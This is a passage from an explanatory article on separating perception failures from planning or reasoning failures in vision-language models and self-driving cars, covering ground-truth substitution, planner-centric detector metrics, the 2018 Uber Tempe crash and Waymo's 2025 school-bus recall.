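MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the best prediction score of the nine models in the study, with 21 of 342 strings correct. All nine are small open models, so larger ones may do better. Changing the prompt, for instance by spelling out the steps or telling the model not to copy the original, made no consistent difference.

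Wang and colleagues used only characters that become other readable characters when turned upside down, so "68" becomes "89". The models therefore had to read ordinary characters in both pictures, and the high scores in the middle column are not evidence that they can read upside-down writing.

They also repeated the test without pictures by typing the string into the prompt. The models again did far worse at predicting the turned string than at repeating it. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out the transformation, so a better vision encoder alone would probably not remove it.

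A second test used pictures whose meaning changes when they are rotated, such as a drawing that shows one thing upright and another upside down. The models had to pick the rotated version of a picture from four candidates. They scored between 18% and 26%, and guessing would give 25%. This is better evidence of a problem with vision, because the correct picture was among the choices and the models did not have to transform a string.

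## Perception or planning: testing which part of a driving system failed

The vision-language models that could read "68" but not predict "89" failed mainly at reasoning rather than reading. A driving system can likewise fail at planning or at perception. A car that passes a stopped school bus, as some Waymo cars did in 2025, may have missed the bus's flashing lights, or detected them and still planned to drive on. Engineers can tell these cases apart through ground-truth substitution, in which they give the planning software the true scene and check whether it repeats the mistake.

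### Rerunning the planner on the true scene

The test has four steps:

1. Record the run, including the sensor data, the objects that perception reported and the plan that the car followed.
2. Reconstruct the true scene, usually by having people label every object in the recording.
3. Rerun the planner on the true scene, with the same map, route and starting speed.
4. Compare the new plan with the original, judging both by what would happen in the true scene.

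Rerunning the planner on the recorded perception output is also useful. If that doesn't reproduce the original plan, the plan for the true scene could differ because of something other than perception, such as timing.

The car passed too close to the cyclist after its perception system had labelled her a post. If the planner leaves a proper gap when given the correct label, the mislabelling caused the close pass. If the gap is still too small, better perception alone would not have prevented it.

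Often both stages are partly at fault, so it helps to measure each one's share. Write p for the true scene and q for the perceived scene. The planner chooses the plan π(p) when given the true scene and π(q) when given the perceived one. U(a; p) is the utility of carrying out plan a in the true scene. The total loss compares the best available plan with the one the car followed:

total loss = U(best; p) − U(π(q); p).

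Adding and subtracting U(π(p); p) splits this into two parts:

- planning part = U(best; p) − U(π(p); p)
- perception part = U(π(p); p) − U(π(q); p)

For the cyclist, the utilities might be as follows.

| Plan | When it is chosen | Utility in the true scene |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | Best available plan | −1 |
| Pass her with a narrow gap | Planner, given the true scene | −10 |
| Pass almost touching her | Planner, given a post | −100 |

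The planning part is −1 − (−10) = 9 and the perception part is −10 − (−100) = 90, for a total of 99. Perfect perception would remove 90 of these points, but a perfect planner might remove none, because the best way to pass a post could still take the car very close to the cyclist.

The perception part can be negative, but the planning part can't, because no plan is better than the best one. Suppose perception also reports a car ahead that isn't there, and the planner therefore slows down and stays behind the cyclist, which has a utility of −3. The perception part is then −7, and the total loss is only 2. The car did nearly the right thing for the wrong reason, and an engineer who looked only at the total would miss both faults.

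### Where the split can mislead

The perception part of the loss depends on how well the planner tolerates ordinary detector errors. Every detector misplaces objects slightly and sometimes loses one for a moment. Suppose a planner drives well when given the true positions of objects, but hits a parked car that the detector placed 20 centimetres too far to the right. The formula attributes the whole loss to perception, although many engineers would blame the planner for leaving so little room.

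In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that would cause a crash while scoring as well as possible on standard measures of detection. They tested two planners in five simulated traffic scenarios, first adjusting the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any scenario. In one left turn across oncoming traffic, the car crashed although the detections contained only one miss against 383 hits, with an average position error of 12 centimetres. Most of the detections that led to crashes scored better than 99% of the real detector's results.

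Small random changes to these errors often prevented the crash, so such combinations may be rare. Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate how often these combinations would occur on a road.

*MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems in simulation, checks whether the planner's plan would hit any object that the earlier stages reported. Objects those stages missed therefore don't count against the planner. But the check can also miss a planner that leaves too little room for errors in reported positions, since a plan can clear a parked car's reported position and still hit the car.

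Prediction complicates the split because it comes between perception and planning. If engineers rerun prediction along with the planner, prediction errors count towards the planning part. Engineers can separate the two with another run, in which they give the planner the true scene and what everyone in it did next. If the utility of that plan is −4, the 9 points for planning divide into 3 for planning itself and 6 for prediction. However, no real system could know the future so exactly, and what the cyclist did next may have depended on what the car did.

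The test also needs a record of the true scene. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) used recordings in which trained annotators had labelled the objects picked up by the test cars' own lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If the lidar missed an object, the annotators would probably leave it out of the "true" scene too. A simulator provides an exact record, but its images may differ from those of a real road.

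Once the rerun car brakes where the recorded car did not, the rest of the recording no longer matches the rerun. Sadeghi and colleagues worked out the other vehicles' movements once and kept them fixed. This made little difference in their scenarios, where the vehicles hardly interacted, but it would matter more when cars are merging. *CriticalScenes* (2026) warns that a plan that looks reasonable when compared with a recording may behave differently in closed-loop testing, where the system keeps replanning and the car's actions change what it encounters next.

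### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Engineers can also use the comparison between π(p) and π(q) to grade detectors. Standard scores count missed and false objects but barely account for whether these errors matter for driving. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network as a planner. It uses a map and the objects from the past two seconds to estimate where the car is likely to be at each moment over roughly the next four seconds.

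They ran this planner once on the true objects and once on those the detector reported. They compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), summed over the moments. They call the result planning KL-divergence (PKL), and a perfect detector scores zero.

Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner assigns 90% to driving on and 10% to stopping. If a falsely detected truck straight ahead reverses these figures, the divergence is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or 1.76 with natural logarithms. If a falsely detected truck behind the car changes them only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002.

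Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. When they deleted five vehicles from each scene, the standard nuScenes score stayed about the same whether those vehicles were near or far, slow or fast, while PKL gave larger penalties for near and fast ones. They also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in a scene was more dangerous, choosing cases where the two measures disagreed. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This supports PKL, though some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

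PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much worse it gets. Li and Yang point out that a slight swerve into a real cone changes the plan less than a wide detour around a cone that isn't there, but does far more harm. They therefore use a planner that gives every plan an explicit utility, and compare the utilities it assigns under the true and perceived scenes.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road 6 metres wide, and a cone sits somewhere on a line across the road. The penalty for driving on is 10 if the cone is in the car's path and 0 otherwise, while the penalty for braking hard is always 5. The last row below adds a case to their example.

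| Position of the cone | Utility of driving on | Utility of braking | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 2–3 m left of centre | 0 | −5 | Drive on |
| Perceived: 0–1 m left of centre | −10 | −5 | Brake |
| Perceived: 2–3 m right of centre | 0 | −5 | Drive on |

Misplacing the cone by 2 metres causes a needless stop, with a perception part of 5, but misplacing it by 5 metres does no harm. Li and Yang prove that, for a choice between two plans, any perception error splits into a component that affects the choice and one that doesn't. For the needless stop, only a third of the squared error affects the choice.

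Their score, TIP, takes the best plan for the true scene, a*, and finds the alternative plan a against which the error reduces its advantage most. If EU stands for expected utility, which allows for uncertainty about the scene,

TIP = min over a of { [EU(q, a*) − EU(q, a)] − [EU(p, a*) − EU(p, a)] }.

For the needless stop, driving on has an advantage of 5 in the true scene and −5 in the perceived one, so the score is −10. The score can also be negative when the plan doesn't change, so TIP flags near misses that add nothing to the loss defined above.

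An error can also be harmless because it is already too late to avoid a collision. Li and Yang simulated a car travelling at 14 metres per second, with settings that favour comfort, so that it needed about 30 metres to stop. TIP rated missing a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead as worse than missing one 20 metres ahead, which the car could not have avoided even if it had detected it. That is right for a single moment, but it could mislead a crash investigator, because perception may have missed the same obstacle earlier, when there was still time to stop. The investigator therefore has to start the substitution early enough to include that earlier error.

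A car that could brake harder needed only about 20 metres, so the same miss can be harmless for one planner and serious for another. Li and Yang therefore warn against comparing scores from different planners.

They also applied the measures to a detector during training. The standard score tended to rise over all 15 passes through the data, but TIP and PKL improved little after the seventh. Ten drivers judged which error was worse in pairs of scenarios that the measures ranked differently. The drivers agreed with TIP over the standard score 82% of the time, but over PKL only 61% of the time. Using explicit utilities seems to help, but much less than taking the planner into account at all.

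### Small errors that lead to bad plans

Engineers can test how well a planner tolerates perception errors by rerunning it on many slightly wrong versions of the same scene. The errors have to be realistic, since a planner can hardly be expected to drive well if half the cars are missing from its input. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to imitate the errors of a particular detector. Given the true objects and a map, the network produces a list of objects like the detector's, with some missing, misplaced or duplicated.

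Several numbers control which errors appear. For each scene, the network estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and values near the mean produce the most typical errors. A search program changes the numbers in small steps to bring the planned path closer to another road user. It can move each number at most κ standard deviations from its mean, so a small κ keeps the errors close to typical ones.

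Hanselmann and colleagues tested a planner that had learned to imitate human drivers. They trained a separate version on each detector's output, so each version's training data included that detector's usual errors. The table shows the share of nuScenes scenes in which the planned path for the next three seconds hit something.

| Detector | Its real output | Imitated typical errors | Worst errors found, κ = 1 | Worst errors found, κ = 3 |
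|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The largest relative rise was 85%, from 3.36% to 6.20% with BEVFormer. Hanselmann and colleagues found that the errors behind the collisions were about the same size as DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. The errors behind the collisions mostly affected the car's speed, for instance by making the planner accelerate in stationary traffic.

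This is good evidence that small, plausible errors can make a learned planner unsafe, but we can't infer much from the 85% about how often they will. The program searched each scene up to five times for the worst errors it could find, and in about 94% of scenes it found none that caused a collision. The comparison also omits the planner's collision rate when it is given the true objects, so we can't tell how much of the original 3.4% was due to the planner itself.

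### When one network does everything

EMPERROR needs perception to pass a list of objects to planning. End-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, may have no such list for engineers to replace with the true one. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the root cause of a failure is hard to find in systems that drive from sensor data, because perception adds uncertainty. Engineers can still change the scene and see whether the plan changes.

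Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, did this with Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. They distinguish three reasons why such a model might plan to hit an obstacle:

- its internal signals contain no information about the obstacle;
- the part that generates paths can't produce a safe response;
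- the information is there and a safe path is possible, but the information has too little influence on the plan.

One test used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. When the obstacle was there, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced colliding paths. At 8 metres, most paths braked nearly to a stop, but too late. Yet a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal signals whether a scene contained an obstacle, with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 is perfect.

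The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. Cercola and colleagues used reconstructions of real drives in which a vehicle ahead either drove on, as in the recording, or stopped. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, it hit that vehicle 13 times. It never hit the vehicle that drove on.

The plan depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Removing that input changed how far the car planned to travel roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Speed is an incidental cue, like the grass under a cow. In ordinary recordings, a car that has been doing 50 km/h usually keeps doing about 50 km/h, and human drivers usually avoid having to brake hard for a stationary object. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a model that largely ignores other vehicles can score well even in closed-loop simulation, because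 most of the data is uneventful, straight driving.

The model's written reasoning had little influence either. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. In a similar test on another driving model, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from a different scene, and concluded that planning was largely independent of the reasoning.

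As a substitute for giving the planner the true scene, Cercola and colleagues supplied the exact position and shape of the obstacle while Alpamayo generated its path. The model builds a path x in small steps, and they added a term to each step:

new x = x + Δt · v − η ∇E(x).

Here v is the model's own adjustment, Δt is the step size, E is large when the path comes too close to the obstacle, and η sets how strongly the extra term pushes the path away. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% with the model's weights unchanged.

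That fall doesn't measure perception's share of the loss, because the extra term also forces the path to respond. In ordinary ground-truth substitution, the planner receives the truth but may still ignore it. The result shows that the model can generate safe paths. Together with the 0.998, it suggests that the main problem is the link between perception and action.

The 0.998 also needs careful interpretation, because a network can carry information without using it, as with patients' sex in the X-ray networks. Cercola and colleagues got better evidence by replacing the exact obstacle data with an estimate read from the model's own signals. At six new sites, the estimate cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, while the exact data cut it to 6.0%. So most of the information needed to avoid the obstacle was already in the model, at least in these simulated scenes.

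### A true description in place of the picture

Some driving models can answer questions about the scene in text, but the answers may not match what the rest of the model detected. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports a test of ORION, a driving model with separate outputs for perception and language. ORION's answers about hazards contradicted its perception output in 12.9% of the scored frames, and in 84% of those disagreements the simulator showed that the answer was wrong. An engineer who relied on the answers would often blame perception for errors in the language output.

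*VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, warns of a related problem with asking a model to describe a picture before solving the puzzle. The description may fail the check but still be good enough to solve the puzzle.

A better test follows the logic of ground-truth substitution and replaces the picture with a correct written description. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tried this on physics and geometry problems with diagrams. It gave five vision-language models from 2025 each question alone, with its diagram, and with a human-written description. The table shows average accuracy.

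| Problems | Question only | With the diagram | With a true description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (physics) | 28.6% | 28.7% | 39.0% |
| PhysUniBench (physics) | 33.9% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| SeePhys (physics) | 22.9% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 13.1% | 46.9% | 73.2% |
| OlympiadBench (geometry) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |

The earlier formula also works here if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On Geometry3K, misreading accounts for 73.2 − 46.9 = 26.3 of the points lost, and reasoning for the other 26.8. On OlympiadBench, the losses are 0.3 points from misreading and 67.6 from reasoning. Better vision would therefore raise the Geometry3K score a lot but barely change the OlympiadBench score.

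On geometry, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same with diagrams (65.0%) as with descriptions (67.0%), but its results on individual problems changed much more. With descriptions, it solved 54% of the problems it had got wrong with diagrams. If these figures cover the same mix of problems, it must also have failed about a quarter of those it had solved with diagrams. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence that it rarely misread a diagram. Some descriptions may have left out useful information, and some answers may vary from one run to the next. Running the original diagrams a second time would show how much of the change is due to chance.

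The result also depends on what counts as perception. Jaiswal and colleagues include identifying the principles a diagram depicts, so a description that names the relevant law of physics may already contain part of the reasoning.

No published driving study seems to use this design, although some come close. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) gives models a written traffic rule alongside the picture. On questions about regional rules, the strongest general models scored 58–63% with the right rule and 40–46% with a wrong one. This tests whether a model knows and applies the rule, so a model could fail even after perceiving the road perfectly.

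A driving version would also need the question-only condition, because *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty et al., 2026) found that models sometimes gave confident driving recommendations with no image. The descriptions would need strict limits too. If a person writes "a cyclist is about to swing out around the van", they have already made the prediction, and a correct answer no longer shows that the model could have made it.

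## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian detected but not steadily identified

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never labelled her a pedestrian. The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

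The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame. The report's supporting files include the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which focuses on the driving software.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the median on its left.

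### The last 5.6 seconds

The system could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Radar supplied the first label below, and lidar supplied the rest.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
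| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

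The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

The plan at 1.5 seconds was to pass her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

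### How a new label erased her movement

The system predicted an object's path from its goal and tracking history. The system assigned the goal based on the object's label and location, so it would normally assign a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history listed the places where the system had already detected the object.

When the label changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the system usually treated her as stationary after each change. If the new label lasted, the system assigned her the goal associated with it.

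The discarded positions would have been enough to predict the collision. When the radar detected her, she was about 3 metres from the median. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the lane to the car's left, about 6 metres from the median, judging by the lane widths. She was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, 3.9 seconds later she would be about 13 metres from the median, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. This estimate is rough, but it requires only two positions and no label.

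The prediction probably had another problem besides the lost history. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", so the system had no reason to discard the history. The pedestrian must have moved nearly 2 metres sideways in that time, yet the system still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to "bicycle" seems to have outweighed her actual movement. The NTSB does not draw this conclusion, and it notes that the prediction depended on many factors that its timeline leaves out.

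### Why the system did not expect her to cross

The software treated crossing the road as a pedestrian's goal only if the person was near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from the person's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting them and labelling them a pedestrian. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, although its brick paving looked like a path.

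Uber's software did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although the company knew that people did this. Its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. Operator training also covered jaywalkers, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

### Would correcting one fault have been enough?

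The NTSB attributes the wrong predicted path to a combination of three factors: the system did not identify the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history when its label for her changed, and it could not assign her the goal of crossing there. The NTSB does not test these factors separately. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses this crash to argue that a wrong predicted path does not show whether prediction itself failed or relied on a wrong label.

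Uber reran the recorded sensor data with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. But that version had new prediction rules, new braking rules and other changes, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one change. Ground-truth substitution would instead keep the old software and correct the scene. Neither NTSB document reports such a test, so the answers below are inferences from the published rules and speeds.

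The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 45 mph, it needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact, so any correction had to take effect by then for the car to stop before reaching her.

If the system had steadily labelled her a pedestrian from the first lidar detection, it would have had three seconds before that deadline to predict the crossing from her speed. Correct labels alone could well have prevented the crash. Steady but wrong labels might not have been enough. With a steady "other", the system would have predicted that she would stay still, and with a steady "bicycle", it might have predicted that she would stay in the left lane, as it did for that one second.

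A prediction rule that projected her movement forward regardless of the label could also have prevented the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with fairly gentle braking. Smaller changes look less promising. Letting the system predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere would not have helped, because it never classified her as a pedestrian. Keeping her tracking history might not have been enough if the "bicycle" goal still outweighed it. Uber changed both rules after the crash.

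The car's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take more braking than its limits allowed. In an emergency, it held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The operator got no warning when the delay began. If hard braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

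Removing the delay alone would therefore have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop within the limits, so it would only have started its alarm and gradual slowing a second earlier. For the car to brake hard, its software would also have had to allow hard braking when a crash was unavoidable. The table gives estimates of what would have happened with both changes.

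| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Original limits | 30–35 mph |
| Braking builds up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed | 22–23 mph |
| All the braking the road and tyres allowed, at once | Stops a metre or two short |

The last row assumes that the brakes respond instantly. If they took 0.2 seconds, the car would have reached her at about 14 mph. But she was still walking, so a slower car would have given her more time to get out of the way.

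Tests of the Volvo's own emergency braking suggest that this extra time could have mattered a lot. Uber had arranged for that system to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, with braking from 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit the NTSB gives for the system's pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

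Different braking rules could thus have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it, but only if they had let the car brake much harder. The NTSB accepts that a short delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, but concludes that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### What made the labels change?

The investigation did not establish which property of the woman or the scene produced each label. One plausible explanation is that the software had been exposed to few examples of a person and a bicycle together, although both are familiar objects, since none of the four labels describes someone pushing a bicycle. But that would not obviously explain why the system classified her as a vehicle.

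Darkness probably doesn't explain most of the changes. Lidar supplies its own light, and the pedestrian became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, after most of the changes had happened. Distance may explain the early ones, because she was about 100 metres away when the lidar first detected her, near the maximum range the NTSB gives for it. But it is a poor explanation for the label "other" 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was less than 30 metres away.

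Both NTSB documents describe crosswalks as affecting only the path the software predicted. But both also contain a sentence that attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. That sentence probably confuses classification with path prediction. If the software did use crosswalks to classify pedestrians, the missing crosswalk would have misled it in the same way as missing grass misleads a cow classifier.

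Engineers could have tested this by driving the original system towards a person with and without a bicycle, both at a crosswalk and away from one, but neither document reports such an experiment. Uber's rerun shows that the sensor data contained enough information to label her correctly, although its engineers knew the right answer when they prepared the new software.

The case is better evidence about what happens after an unusual object gets a familiar label. Someone pushing a bicycle can walk straight across a road, while someone riding one usually follows the lane. "Bicycle" was a fair description of part of what the lidar had detected, but the software's assumption about how bicycles move was wrong for one being pushed.

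A system can also fail to classify a pedestrian steadily when there is no bicycle. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian just after another car had struck her. The robotaxi had tracked her for more than 30 seconds and correctly predicted that she would cross its lane, but in the last two seconds it tracked and classified her only intermittently. This system was different from the one in Tempe, and the first collision changed her position and movement as well as her appearance, so the similarity is not evidence of a shared cause.

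### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before impact. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

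An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car entered the straight stretch of road 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This limit seems slightly too strict, because the NTSB counted back from impact the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop, as if it would keep its full speed while braking. Using the stopping distance gives her about 2.6 seconds.

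The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and its self-driving group had no formal safety plan. The NTSB listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

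Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to naming the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that the operator was bound to lose vigilance after 72 uneventful trips round the same route. The NTSB supports part of this argument, concluding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber's self-driving group was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

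The NTSB discusses the labels, the lost history and the braking rules in its findings and analysis, but not in its statement of probable cause. It treats errors as normal in a system under development and criticises Uber for having too few safeguards against them. It recommended that Uber's self-driving group finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists that recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024 and notes that another developer has since acquired the group.

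## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

Robotaxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and early 2026. The buses had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out, the signals they use while children get on or off. On an undivided two-lane road, every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a bus showing these signals (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo says its cars recognised the bus, stopped or began to stop, and then drove on, whereas Uber's software in Tempe never labelled the pedestrian correctly.

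The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after seeing a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a Waymo with nobody at the wheel approaching the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

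### The recall and its stated cause

On 10 December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go back to a workshop, because Waymo had already installed new software in all of them between 5 and 17 November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo gives an explanation that amounts to four steps:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
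2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it calculates that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another "priority vehicle", such as a public bus.
4. A feature that keeps Waymo's cars from blocking priority vehicles overrides the stop, and the car drives on.

The feature in step 4 was not new, but Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software then began to calculate that cars waiting for a school bus were blocking something. Waymo does not explain what was wrong with the new predictions. The software may have predicted that the bus would pull away.

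Better recognition of the bus would not have fixed this. The car had already responded correctly to the bus, and the correct label often contributed to the problem, because the software had to treat the bus as a priority vehicle before it could calculate that the car was blocking it. If engineers ran a ground-truth substitution that changed only the software's input, giving it a perfect description of the bus, its lights and its stop arm, the car would presumably still drive on.

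Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a school bus with active signals and 15 to blocking a priority vehicle. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's software may not work this way. Let s be the software's estimate of the probability that the signals are active, and b its estimate of the probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. The car drives on if 15b is greater than 10s.

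| | s | b | 10s | 15b | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictions | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 1.5 | Stays |
| New predictions | 95% | 80% | 9.5 | 12 | Drives on |
| New predictions, perfect recognition | 100% | 80% | 10 | 12 | Drives on |

With perfect recognition, the value of b at which the car drives on is 67% instead of 63%, which makes little difference when the prediction is this wrong.

Waymo repaired the fault by changing the priority, so that the software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying put for a school bus with active signals. In the example, this is like adding a rule that the car stays whenever s is above 50%, whatever the value of b. Waymo could have corrected the predictions instead, which would probably have been enough in most cases, since the feature had caused no such trouble under the old method.

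Changing the priority is the safer fix because it works even when the predictions are wrong. Better predictions also would not help when a public bus really is waiting behind the Waymo. The prediction that the car is blocking the bus is then correct, but the car still has to wait for the children.

### Incidents that the stated cause does not fit

Waymo's explanation is specific, and the dates give it some support. Its engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't seem to cover every incident.

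At least one incident probably happened before the August release. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In the recall report, however, Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September.

The totals don't match either. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November, Austin's school district had counted 19 violations, and Atlanta's six bring the total to 25. Some violations may not have led to a citation, so we can't conclude that the other 13 had a different cause.

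The videos are better evidence, and Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the recall's explanation does not match them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he writes that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that at least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Waymo's description could fit a car that had just begun to slow, but not one that never slowed. Koopman does not give a count, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem the recall leaves unexplained. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that in at least three of the six Atlanta videos, the car crossed a double yellow line to get round the bus. In the others, it slowed or briefly stopped and then continued.

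A car that drives past a stopped school bus at a steady speed may have failed to detect the bus's signals. Waymo seems to have considered this possibility, because it told The Independent that it had worked with Austin's school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". The district had offered its buses for tests in a parking lot in early December, according to School Transportation News. Waymo would have had less need for this data if a wrong priority had been the only fault, although a careful company might collect it anyway. The November software also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which the recall report does not describe.

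### A wrong answer from a remote worker

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a cause that the recall report does not mention. The NTSB describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus.

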